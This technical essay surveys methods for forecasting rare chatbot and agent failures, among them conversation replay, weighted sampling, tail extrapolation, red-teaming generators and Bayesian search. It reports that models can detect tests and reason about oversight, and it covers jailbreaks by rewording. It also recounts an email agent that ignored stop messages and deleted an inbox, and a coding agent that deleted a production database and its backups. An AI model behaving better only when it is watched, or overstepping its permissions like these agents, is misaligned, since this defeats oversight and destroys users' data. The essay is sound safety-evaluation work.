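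Replay also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Given complete conversations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of those in six groups of conventional tests as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. While answering, GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, compared with 0.8% to 76% in the conventional tests. Someone running a Bayesian search could apply the same check to the final prompts, since a rewritten prompt may look more like a test than the logged prompt it came from.

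Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to replay. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge mistook the imitated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without this extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

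### Replay without private logs

Outside researchers can replay WildChat conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them, and the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent logs. That is a good result for conversations two or three years old, but WildChat was less helpful for comparing models. The forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would be right half the time.

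Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the grader had no access to it, the average error for misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. Williams and colleagues could not rule out chance as the cause.

WildChat's shortage of agentic conversations also makes the forecasts less accurate. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks were about 37 times as large as for the others.

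### How rare a failure replay can find

Rare failures need enormous samples. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a replay of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

A developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce that failure about ten times daily. In OpenAI's experiments, the practical limit was about one failure in 200,000 messages.

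With failures this rare, even a very accurate grader would flag far more safe replies than dangerous ones. Replay also normally samples one reply per prompt, so a prompt that gets a dangerous reply one time in 50 will usually look safe.

### Sampling risky prompts more often

Williams and colleagues suggest a remedy for rare failures, which is to sample risky conversations more often and correct for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in real traffic and Q(x) its probability in the tester's sample. After N tests, the estimated prevalence is

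(1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A prompt that is 50 times as common in the sample as in real traffic therefore counts for a fiftieth.

Suppose 100 prompts in a log of 1 million cause a dangerous answer, so the prevalence is 0.01%. Medicine questions make up 1% of the log and include 90 of the 100. A random sample of 4,000 prompts will contain 0.4 failures on average, which is too few to estimate the prevalence. If the tester uses 2,000 of the 4,000 tests on medicine questions, these will produce about 18 failures. Each failure is weighted by medicine's share of the log divided by its share of the tests, which is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 18 × 0.02/4,000, or 0.009%.

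The other 2,000 tests will miss the remaining ten failing prompts about 98% of the time, and the estimate will then be slightly too low. But if they find one, it counts as 1.98 failures and raises the estimate to nearly 0.06%, about six times the true rate. The accuracy of weighted sampling therefore depends on how well the tester can predict where the failures are, since a single failure found elsewhere can dominate the estimate.

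In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a program that learns which prompts are more likely to cause failures. They replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with blanks and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. The program starts by sampling all values equally, then repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the values that appear in failures. This works because the failures cluster. On one problem, 82% of one model's errors came from versions in which a certain fraction was 2/7. For the same precision, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than equal sampling in the best case and 3.7 times fewer in a less favourable one.

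A tester with a prompt pool could do something similar. Every logged prompt has the same P, and the surrogate from a Bayesian search could supply Q by giving prompts with high predicted scores a greater chance of selection. The search would then also estimate how common failures are. How much this saves depends on whether failures cluster as neatly on real prompts as they do on templates.

A failure can also be rare because a prompt gets a harmful reply only once in thousands of tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample replies from an altered copy of the target model that gives harmful replies more often, then apply the same kind of correction. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But their method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial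 chatbots. They also found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so one wording is a poor guide to how safely the model handles a request.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates a very small probability as the product of several larger ones. The method tests 1,000 random prompts and keeps the worst tenth, which sets a cut-off. It makes small random changes to these prompts to produce a second set of 1,000, all at least as bad as the cut-off, then keeps the worst tenth of that set and produces a third set in the same way. If 200 prompts in the third set pass the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

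They looked for one kind of failure, a reply that runs on for at least 20,000 tokens and wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they estimated its probability at 0.034% from 3,700 tests. Plain random sampling would have found only about one such reply in that many tests. The method also returns the prompts that caused the failures and needs no access to the model's internals.

These prompts, however, are nothing like what a user would type. Each consists of 40 tokens chosen by a random calculation from another language model's embeddings, and Sonnet's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Using embeddings from a different model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate prevalence in real use.

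To make the method realistic, a tester would need small random changes that turn one plausible prompt into another without favouring any kind of prompt more than real traffic does. A language model can write plausible rewrites, but they would probably drift towards the phrasing the model produces most often, which would make the multiplied probabilities wrong.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a sample

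Another approach is to measure moderately rare failures and extrapolate to rarer ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's failure rate p, which is the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest rates increase with the number of prompts. Let p(n) be the failure rate that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

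−log(−log p(n)) = A + B log n.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest failure rates in a sample and extend it to larger n. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p by the same factor. For example, if one prompt in 100 has a failure rate of at least 10⁻³ and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻², −log₁₀ p has fallen from 3 to 2, a factor of two thirds. Its next two values are therefore 1.33 and 0.89, so one prompt in 10,000 should fail at least 4.6% of the time and one in 100,000 at least 13% of the time.

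Jones, Tong and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, p was the probability that the model being tested would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation to measure than grading many replies. They used samples of 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure rate among 90,000 others, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual rate. Across all sample sizes, 72% were this close and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. A simpler method, which fits a curve to the whole sample instead of its extremes, forecast too low a rate 72% of the time.

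The forecast is a number, so the developer learns that a bad prompt probably exists but not what it is. It also relies on users' prompts resembling the sample, which is a strong assumption when a language model wrote the sample. The ten worst prompts may also not reveal a different kind of failure. If a sample has no questions about a child who has taken two syrups, those ten prompts will be about something else, and the line will show how that other failure grows.

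Jones, Tong and colleagues fairly point out that optimisation can find failures so rare that they never occur in practice, and can miss others because it searches the wrong kind of prompt or stops at a local peak. Restricting a Bayesian search to a realistic input region helps with the first problem but not the second.

### Training a language model to write realistic prompts

A language model can write prompts that nobody has sent yet, but it needs a constraint to keep them realistic. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to write prompts that lead to unsafe replies and are also likely as text. It draws on adaptive stress testing, an engineering method for finding a system's most likely failures. On one Llama model, its prompts succeeded 5.1 times as often as the comparison prompts and were 2.1 times as likely under an unmodified language model.

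A single setting controls how much success the generator trades for likelihood. A sufficiently harmful reply can therefore outweigh the penalty for a very odd prompt, as it can with the wording penalty in Bayesian red teaming. A safer way to find the worst realistic prompt would be to set a minimum level of realism and maximise harm only among prompts that meet it.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, also trains language models to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes the lab's "propensity bound" as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses match a plain-language description.

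A simple case shows how a prompt generator can provide a lower bound. Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x among realistic prompts and q(x) its probability under the generator, and suppose that the generator writes only prompts that cause the failure. Then

log(prevalence) ≥ average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over the generator's prompts.

If the generator chooses evenly among 100 failing prompts, q is 0.01 for each. If p, the probability of each prompt in realistic use, is one in a billion, then p/q is one in 10 million, and the prevalence of failures is at least that. It could be far higher, because there may be 10,000 failing prompts, of which the generator found only 100. The bound also depends on p, which in practice is likely to be a language model's estimate of what users write.

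### Searching for kinds of prompt

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of prompt instead of single prompts. A category is a short description, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. One language model proposes categories and another writes typical prompts for each. Both learned from public logs such as WildChat, which helps keep the prompts natural. A grader scores the target model's replies, and the average of these scores is the category's score. A filter steers the search away from prompts that openly ask for bad behaviour.

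They tried two search methods. One uses reinforcement learning to train the first model to propose higher-scoring categories. In the other, a language model describes what the worst prompts so far have in common, and the search then tests new prompts from that category, broader versions of it and random categories. The second method tended to find bad categories sooner, especially with few tests. Both did better than picking categories at random, across seven target models and 12 rules of good conduct.

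Some of the failures would have been hard to guess. When asked about future technology, one model was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity if the question was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. A surrogate based on embeddings might miss such a combination, because a prompt's language and requested format can seem unrelated to its subject.

Rahn and colleagues liken the random search to simulating a deployment, but a simulation estimates how common each failure is, while their comparison counts only the score of the worst category found. A bad category could also be rare in real traffic if it combines several unusual features. Averaging can hide the worst replies, because one reply that recommends a fatal dose hardly raises the average score of 50 replies if the rest are harmless. A tester could keep the categories but rank them by their worst confirmed reply.

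Other tools generate complete test scenarios. Anthropic used Bloom to build tests for four kinds of misbehaviour, including self-preservation and long-running sabotage, and ran them on 16 models. Designing and generating the tests took only a few days. For each model, Bloom reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the misbehaviour. This share is useful for comparing models, but it isn't an estimate of prevalence because it depends on the scenarios Bloom generates.

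Models can still rank in much the same order on invented scenarios as on real prompts. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often a grader objected to their replies to WildChat prompts. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because WildChat prompts give some indication of serious misbehaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

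### Evolving varied failures

Evolutionary search starts with a collection of prompts, changes them at random or with a language model, tests the results, and keeps the ones that score highest. It can also keep the best prompt for each subject or type of harm, to avoid collecting hundreds of versions of one failure. It needs no kernel and no assumption about how scores vary across an embedding space, but without a surrogate it has to run a test to find out whether a change was useful.

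In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used evolution and a simpler method that generates and tests prompts in bulk. They found more than 1,300 patterns of strange or harmful behaviour in six open models. One model answered an English question about a lifeboat in Russian, and another made a sexual suggestion to someone who had asked how to clean grout. Their version of evolution uses the target model's internals, so it would not work on a model that the tester can reach only through a chat window. The simpler method does not need access to the internals.

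They then grouped similar prompts and sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly 100%. These rates apply to the prompts the search found, so a prompt with a 100% failure rate could be one that no user will ever send.

The searches also exploited gaps in the grader's instructions. An early grader for self-harm, for example, flagged advice to put ice on the skin. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review what the searches found, and revised the instructions until the grader consistently agreed with the reviewers. But these instructions cover only the reply, so a prompt would still have to pass a realism check before it could count as a credible worst case. The question about grout, for instance, dwells on how dirty the user is getting. A real user might mention this, but it also looks like a detail that a search adds because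 it helps produce a failure.

### Which method to use

| Method | What keeps prompts realistic | Number of tests | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Users wrote them | Hundreds of thousands | Prevalence of fairly common failures |
| Weighted sampling | The log, if the tester samples from one | Often thousands | Prevalence of a rare failure, with examples |
| Tail extrapolation | The sample it starts from | About 1,000 prompts, often with many replies each | Forecast of the highest failure rate |
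| Trained generator | A likelihood score or training on logs | Many, including those used in training | New failing prompts or categories |
| Evolutionary search | A separate filter | Many | Varied failures |
| Bayesian search | The estimated input region | Hundreds to a few thousand | The highest-scoring prompt found |

Replay is the best choice for a developer who has recent logs and wants to know whether a new model will make ordinary failures more common. It doesn't depend on similar prompts having similar scores, and the developer can check the forecasts after release. If the new model is a minor update, the old model's failure rates may predict the new rates just as accurately, but they can't reveal a new kind of failure, as replay can.

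Weighted sampling makes better use of the tests when the developer already knows about a dangerous failure and needs to estimate how common it is. Tail extrapolation is more useful for deciding whether it is safe to go from a small trial to a much larger release. It should not be the only evidence for a failure that could kill someone, because some of its forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten.

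Trained generators and evolutionary search suit a developer who can run many tests and wants a varied set of failures to repair. Searching by category is particularly helpful for this, because it gives the developer a description of the weakness as well as examples of it. If the log is small or old, a generator can also write about products and situations missing from it.

Bayesian search is easiest to justify when tests are scarce, the grader can tell severe harm from mild harm, and the tester wants the single worst realistic prompt. For example, a doctor may have to grade every reply about medicines, which limits the tester to 1,000 tests. Within that limit, a search can find much rarer failures than replay can, but only if similar prompts produce less dangerous replies whose scores guide the search towards those failures. If every neighbouring prompt gets a completely safe reply, the surrogate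 has no evidence of where the failure is, and the search may do no better than random sampling.

A developer with enough resources can combine the methods. The developer would start with replay, to measure the common failures and find starting points for the search. They would then use Bayesian search to look for worse replies to prompts close to those failures, reserving part of the budget for subjects where replay found no failures. Once people have confirmed the worst prompts, the developer can sample similar conversations more heavily from the log to estimate how often users run into the same failure.

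## Which assumptions fail for language models

The method relies on five assumptions that are reasonable for fuel rods. None holds fully for language models, but some fail much worse than others, and some matter only for certain kinds of harm.

### Inputs do not choose themselves

Bachoc and colleagues note that industrial applications usually have fewer uncontrollable external conditions than applications exposed to the environment. The burn-up of a fuel rod, for example, follows from the physics of the reactor. A chatbot's prompts come from people, including some who want it to fail.

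The survey in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) counted 168 men and 60 women who had jailbroken a chatbot. Many wanted to explore its limits, to entertain themselves or to get information it had refused to give. Such users also copy each other. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracks the popularity of jailbreaks through 2023, using votes on a website that collects them. It assumes that novices pick well-known jailbreaks while experienced users follow the latest, so even a log with many jailbreaks will soon be out of date.

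These users also learn from the model's responses. If a person tries 50 prompts that each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%, and they will reuse and share the one that worked. In effect, they run their own search, which isn't limited to an input region.

We can see how much this matters by splitting the total failure rate in two:

total failure rate = (1 − w) × r_in + w × r_out

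Here w is the share of traffic outside the input region, r_in is the failure rate inside it and r_out is the failure rate outside. Suppose that w is 0.1%, one prompt in 100,000 fails inside the region, and one in 20 fails outside. The total is then

0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00001 + 0.00005 = 0.00006.

A service with 100 million prompts a day would have about 1,000 failures inside the region and 5,000 outside. If the developer found and repaired every failure inside, the total would fall by only a sixth. (To count severity as well, replace the two failure rates with average harm.)

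Searching the region gives no information about r_out. For past traffic, the tester can estimate r_out with few tests by replaying logged prompts that the membership rule rejected. If one in 20 of these prompts causes a failure, replaying 200 would produce about ten failures. This estimate does not cover prompts that people will invent in response to the new model. For those, the tester needs separate red-teaming with no realism limit, and the developer needs to monitor incoming prompts after release.

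The assumption is accurate enough, however, for harm that people run into by accident. A tired parent is not looking for an overdose, so they will not keep rewording the question until the model recommends one. The model may still fail more often on unusual prompts, but even if it failed on them ten times as often as on ordinary ones, the excluded 0.1% of prompts would cause only about 1% of failures.

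### The process that produced the logs continues

A log of past fuel rods is useful because the next rods will burn according to the same physics. Even for reactors, this assumption can fail, as it did when one reactor switched fuel designs.

The requests people make of a chatbot change for many more reasons. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, third-party tools and connectors, seasonal patterns, and privacy changes that affect which conversations a developer may use. A more capable model also attracts different requests. For example, people don't ask a chatbot to tidy an inbox until it can open one, so a log from before it had that ability will contain no such requests, however large the log is.

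The search results don't show that this has happened, because the surrogate fits the scores as well as before and the search still returns a worst prompt. Only the test on later weeks would show it, where a growing share of traffic would fall outside the region.

The drift measured so far has been modest. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, using older conversations alone caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Old prompts can also reveal new failures. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. After GPT-5.4's release, they audited a sample of about 700,000 replies and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The sample was large enough to reveal any kind that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies, provided the audit recognises every kind that appears at least ten times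 in the sample.

For successive versions of one chatbot, a recent log is probably a good guide to the inputs the next version will receive. But Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. Their figures are also averages over many conversations, so a single new kind of request could produce the worst credible input without noticeably changing them.

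The tester can refit the region regularly, but a new tool has no logs to fit it to. A developer can first release the tool to a small group, log how they use it, and search again before the wider release. Old scores also become less useful when the model changes. If a prompt's scores on the old and new models have a correlation of 0.6, knowing the old score reduces the standard deviation of the new one by only a fifth. The tester can use old scores to decide which prompts to test first, but still has to test them on the new model.

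### Similar inputs have similar scores

Moving a little burn-up from one height of a rod to another changes k only slightly, so the result for one curve helps predict the results for similar curves. This can fail for language models, because a chatbot can refuse a request and then comply with a paraphrase of it.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* measured how often this happens. It used 370 harmful requests and 250 harmless prompts, each written in five ways: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question.

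| Model | Harmful requests that got an unsafe response in the standard wording | The same, in at least one of the five wordings | Harmless prompts answered in the standard wording but refused in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

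Random variation in the responses does not explain the increase. The researchers sent the standard wording to two of the models five times, with random word choice at a minimum. No safe verdict became unsafe, although DeepSeek-V3 phrased its response differently nearly every time. The models are now old, and a translation is a larger change than a small edit, but between 5% and 13% of the requests were safe in the standard wording and unsafe in another.

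However, failures were correlated across wordings of the same request. If they had been independent, between 26% and 58% of requests would have failed in at least one wording, but only 12% to 28% did. A surrogate can therefore use the score for one wording to help predict the scores for the others.

A model's average behaviour can stay the same when the wording of its prompts changes. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested how four models decide what to protect first, for example a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Paraphrasing 262 of the prompts caused no statistically reliable change in the average choices. Stable averages help when estimating a rate, but a search for the worst prompt depends on individual scores.

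Smoothness also differs between models. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested models on about 10,000 harmless prompts, consisting of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7% of them. By the paper's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly contradicted its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure increases with differences in how the model processes the two prompts, so it is not a simple count of reversals. Still, the result suggests that a model's overall refusal rate gives little idea of how smooth its scores are.

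*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps harm scores on a grid by how indirect a request is and how much authority the writer claims. For Llama-3-8B, 94% of the filled squares scored above 0.5, and for GPT-5-Mini none did. For GPT-OSS-20B, 64% did, with safe and unsafe squares mixed together, and a small change to a prompt could move it from a safe square to an unsafe one or back. Each square shows only the worst prompt found there, so the maps don't show how the models respond to typical prompts. A surrogate would probably be least reliable on GPT-OSS-20B, which is also where a good surrogate would help a search most.

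Some jumps in the score come from the grader. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to score refusals that differed only in wording. On some prompts, the scores differed by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A jump in score between similar prompts can cause a search based on a Gaussian process to miss a high-scoring prompt. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, with a prior mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and two paraphrases have a modelled correlation of 0.82, as before. If the first scores 1, the Gaussian process predicts 1.4 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Suppose the second would really score 9, nearly seven standard deviations above the prediction. If the highest score so far is 6, the second paraphrase has an expected improvement of about 0.000007, compared with 0.06 for a prompt unlike anything tested so far. The search will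 almost certainly never test the second paraphrase.

If the search happens to test the failing prompt, the surrogate has to fit two very different scores for almost the same input. It can do this with a much shorter length-scale, but it then treats neighbouring prompts as unrelated everywhere, even where scores are smooth, and the search becomes little better than random. It can also attribute the difference to noise. With a noise standard deviation of 4, the surrogate predicts only 3.8 for the failing prompt, which has just scored 9.

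The tester can check for this before relying on the surrogate. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used a semivariogram, a tool from the same geological tradition as the Gaussian process. It plots, against distance d,

γ(d) = half the average squared difference between the scores of two prompts about d apart.

They applied it to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and scored each prompt by the model's accuracy on a task. On two tasks, the scores of different prompts became unrelated once the prompts were a small distance apart. On a third, the scores stayed related over about four times that distance. Harm scores may behave differently, but a tester can check by drawing the same plot from the first few hundred results.

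For example, suppose scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.04, and repeated tests show that 0.01 of this is noise. If near-identical prompts already have a γ of 0.03, jumps between wordings account for the other 0.02. Close neighbours share only the remaining 0.01 of variance. Their true scores then have a correlation of 0.01/0.03, or 0.33, so knowing one exactly removes only 11% of the variance of the other.

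A surrogate can allow for jumps if the tester adds a second part to the kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ₁² exp(−d²/ℓ²) + σ₂² (the second part only when x and x′ are the same prompt)

The second part, unlike noise, stays the same each time the tester repeats a prompt. If each part accounts for half the variance in the example, the expected improvement of the untested paraphrase rises from 0.000007 to 0.012. The search is then much more likely to try another wording of a request that looked safe.

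Another fix is to search over requests instead of wordings. The tester writes several wordings of each request and uses the highest score among them as the request's score. In the experiment with five wordings, testing one wording found on average 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five, and testing three found 85%. With three wordings per request, 3,000 tests cover only 1,000 requests, but this seems worthwhile if the semivariogram shows large jumps.

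### An input is a fixed vector

Bachoc and colleagues consider each rod at one fixed time, when 18 numbers describe everything about it that varies in the study. The simulator keeps no state between runs, so their order makes no difference. But the same instruction to a language model can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what came before it and what the model has access to.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost control of an email agent called OpenClaw. In her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, for weeks according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent shortens its record of earlier steps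 to make room for new ones, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent started deleting emails and continued, despite her messages telling it to stop, until she reached the computer it was running on. Goldman reports that it deleted the whole inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) refers only to an attempt to delete emails.

A Bayesian search that varied the instruction but always used the test inbox would have missed this failure. The instruction was ordinary, and the agent would have passed every repeat on that inbox. The danger came from the size of the inbox, which an embedding of the instruction doesn't include.

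In a second case, in April 2026, a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a company's staging environment, a copy of its system for testing changes. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent found login details that did not match, tried to fix the problem on its own, and deleted the company's live database and its backups.

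Earlier steps can matter as much as outside systems. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) presents 100 scenarios in which the model has already taken three harmful steps, such as buying a leaked exam paper, and must choose between two safe and two unsafe next steps. With neutral standing instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe step. With an added instruction to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they chose one 91% to 98% of the time. The user's message was identical in both cases, so an embedding of it would not distinguish them.

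The sentence had little effect by itself. When all the earlier steps were safe, none of the 17 models tested chose an unsafe next step more than 8% of the time. The number of harmful earlier steps made a sharp difference. GPT-5.5 chose an unsafe next step at most 3% of the time after one harmful step and 76% of the time after two. Rodríguez Salgado turned off the models' reasoning where possible, which may exaggerate the effect. Even so, a kernel suited to gradual change would model such a threshold badly.

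The risk in one reply is also a poor estimate of the risk in a long run. Williams and colleagues note that an agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each of 200 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of a dangerous action, the chance of at least one is 18%. Rodríguez Salgado's results suggest that the steps are not independent, because one bad step can make another more likely.

The repair is to include the state in the input. Let s describe the state, for example the length of the history, whether the agent has shortened it, how many files there are, and what the agent has permission to change. The tester then searches for the worst realistic pair (x, s), with a kernel such as

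k((x, s), (x′, s′)) = k₁(x, x′) × k₂(s, s′).

The product of the instruction similarity and the state similarity is large only if both are large. If the model passes with a small inbox, the uncertainty about a huge inbox falls only slightly, so the huge one is still worth testing. The log has to contain states as well as messages so the tester can tell which pairs of instruction and state are realistic. Testing just 50 instructions in 20 states each takes 1,000 runs.

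These runs can use simulated tools to avoid risk to live systems. The simulator should also reproduce faults such as service outages and the mismatched login details in the April case, because Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

In ordinary chat, a fixed conversation prefix seems to be enough for many purposes. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several exchanges instead of one reply did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. Treating the input as a fixed vector causes far more trouble when the model can take actions.

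### One number captures harm

Criticality is a single danger with a single measure, but a chatbot can cause several kinds of harm. It can recommend a dangerous dose, reveal someone's address or help with fraud, and the prompts that lead to each have little in common.

The rates of these harms can move in opposite directions from one model version to the next. Williams and colleagues found that between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, forbidden sexual content in real use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies, while hateful content fell from 38 to 18. With GPT-5.4, hateful content rose to 39, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 25 to 16. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) links refusals by GPT-4-series models to both the kind of output requested and the wording of the request.

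If the tester combines the harms into one score, the worst input depends on how they do it. Suppose two prompts have these scores out of 10:

| Prompt | Medical harm | Privacy harm | Equal weights | 70% medical, 30% privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Equal weights make Q the worst input, while the other weights make P the worst. Analysing a fuel rod doesn't require this choice of weights. Munshi and colleagues avoid weights by taking the highest score across ten harm categories, but this assumes that a 9 for bad financial advice is as serious as a 9 for violence. This method can also give neighbouring prompts similar scores for unrelated reasons, which makes the scores harder to model with a surrogate.

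A harm score can also miss the damage a refusal does. If a parent asks how to recognise an overdose and the model refuses, a grader that checks only for dangerous content will give the response a harm score of 0. The refusals of harmless prompts in the experiment with five wordings show that this problem is not rare.

It is better to keep the harms separate. The tester can grade each response for every harm, fit one surrogate per harm, and use each surrogate in turn to choose the next prompt. Every test updates all the surrogates, so ten harms need ten times as much grading but not ten times as many responses. Each harm then has its own worst credible input, which the tester can give to a relevant expert, such as a pharmacist for the doses or a privacy lawyer for the addresses.

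## What a search result supports and how to report it

If people confirm that a response found by the search is dangerous and that its prompt is realistic, the tester knows that the worst case is at least that bad. A search that finds nothing gives no upper bound, because it tested only a few thousand prompts and an untested one may still produce a dangerous response.

### Finding a maximum and proving that it is one

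*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) compares these two tasks and notes that nuclear safety authorities may require proof of the worst-case k-effective. Its proofs assume noise-free scores and a known limit, L, on how much the score can change per unit of distance. If L is 10 and a prompt scores 2, no prompt within a distance of 0.1 can score above 3.

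Suppose the score is the same everywhere. The first test finds the maximum, but proving that nothing scores more than ε higher takes about (L/ε)^d tests in d dimensions, because the tester has to check the whole region for hidden peaks. With L = 10 and ε = 1, that is about 1,000 tests in three dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. For other functions, the number of tests is roughly proportional to

∫ dx / (f\* − f(x) + ε)^d, over the whole region,

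where f\* is the maximum. Areas with scores far below f\* add little to the integral, since a score there would have to climb a long way to reach the maximum. This is awkward for safety testing. A chatbot that answers almost every prompt safely has nearly the same score everywhere, which makes it one of the hardest to certify.

Chatbots also lack a convenient L. The two paraphrases in the earlier example scored 1 and 9 but are only 0.45 apart, so L would have to be at least about 18.

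A Bayesian search is useful for finding high scores, but it loses most of its advantage when the task is to rule them out. *Sequential search based on kriging* (Vazquez and Bect, 2011) shows that if the scores follow a Gaussian process, using earlier scores to choose each test cannot beat a good fixed plan for predicting scores across the whole region. The scores don't affect the surrogate's uncertainty, so a plan made in advance can reduce it just as well.

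### What the convergence theorems guarantee

*Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (Vazquez and Bect, 2007) proves that if the search runs forever, expected improvement tests points arbitrarily close to every point in the region. If the function is continuous, the best score found therefore approaches the true maximum.

The theorem requires a closed and bounded region, scores without noise, and a known, fixed kernel, though the tester may estimate the kernel's settings from a first batch of tests. The score function must either be about as smooth as the surrogate's predictions or be a random draw from the Gaussian process, in which case the result holds with probability 1. The kernel also needs the "no-empty-ball" property, which means that uncertainty at a point falls to zero only if tests get arbitrarily close to it.

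Matérn kernels have this property, but the squared exponential does not. The squared exponential describes functions so smooth that their values on one small interval determine them everywhere, so the surrogate can become certain about untested places. Yarotsky (2011), in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, gives an example with a function of one variable that has a single peak at 0. A search that starts at the peak tries −0.63, 0.77, 0.23 and −0.1, then closes in on 0 so fast that its tenth test is within 10⁻⁴³ of it. If another smooth function has the same values at all the tested points but a higher peak in one of the gaps, the search will never find that peak. Yarotsky notes that real searches may run too few tests for this to matter, and that occasional tests from an evenly spread list restore the guarantee, but he still recommends a rougher kernel such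 as the Matérn.

A guarantee that the search will eventually find the maximum is of little use to a tester with only 3,000 tests. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proves that with a fixed, fairly smooth kernel and no noise, the gap between the best score found and the true maximum shrinks at least as fast as a constant times n^(−1/d), where n is the number of tests and d is the number of variables. Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many tests, which is four times as many with two variables and about a million times with 20. After 3,000 tests, the bound is only about a third lower than after one test with 20 variables, and about 1% lower with the 768 coordinates of a typical embedding.

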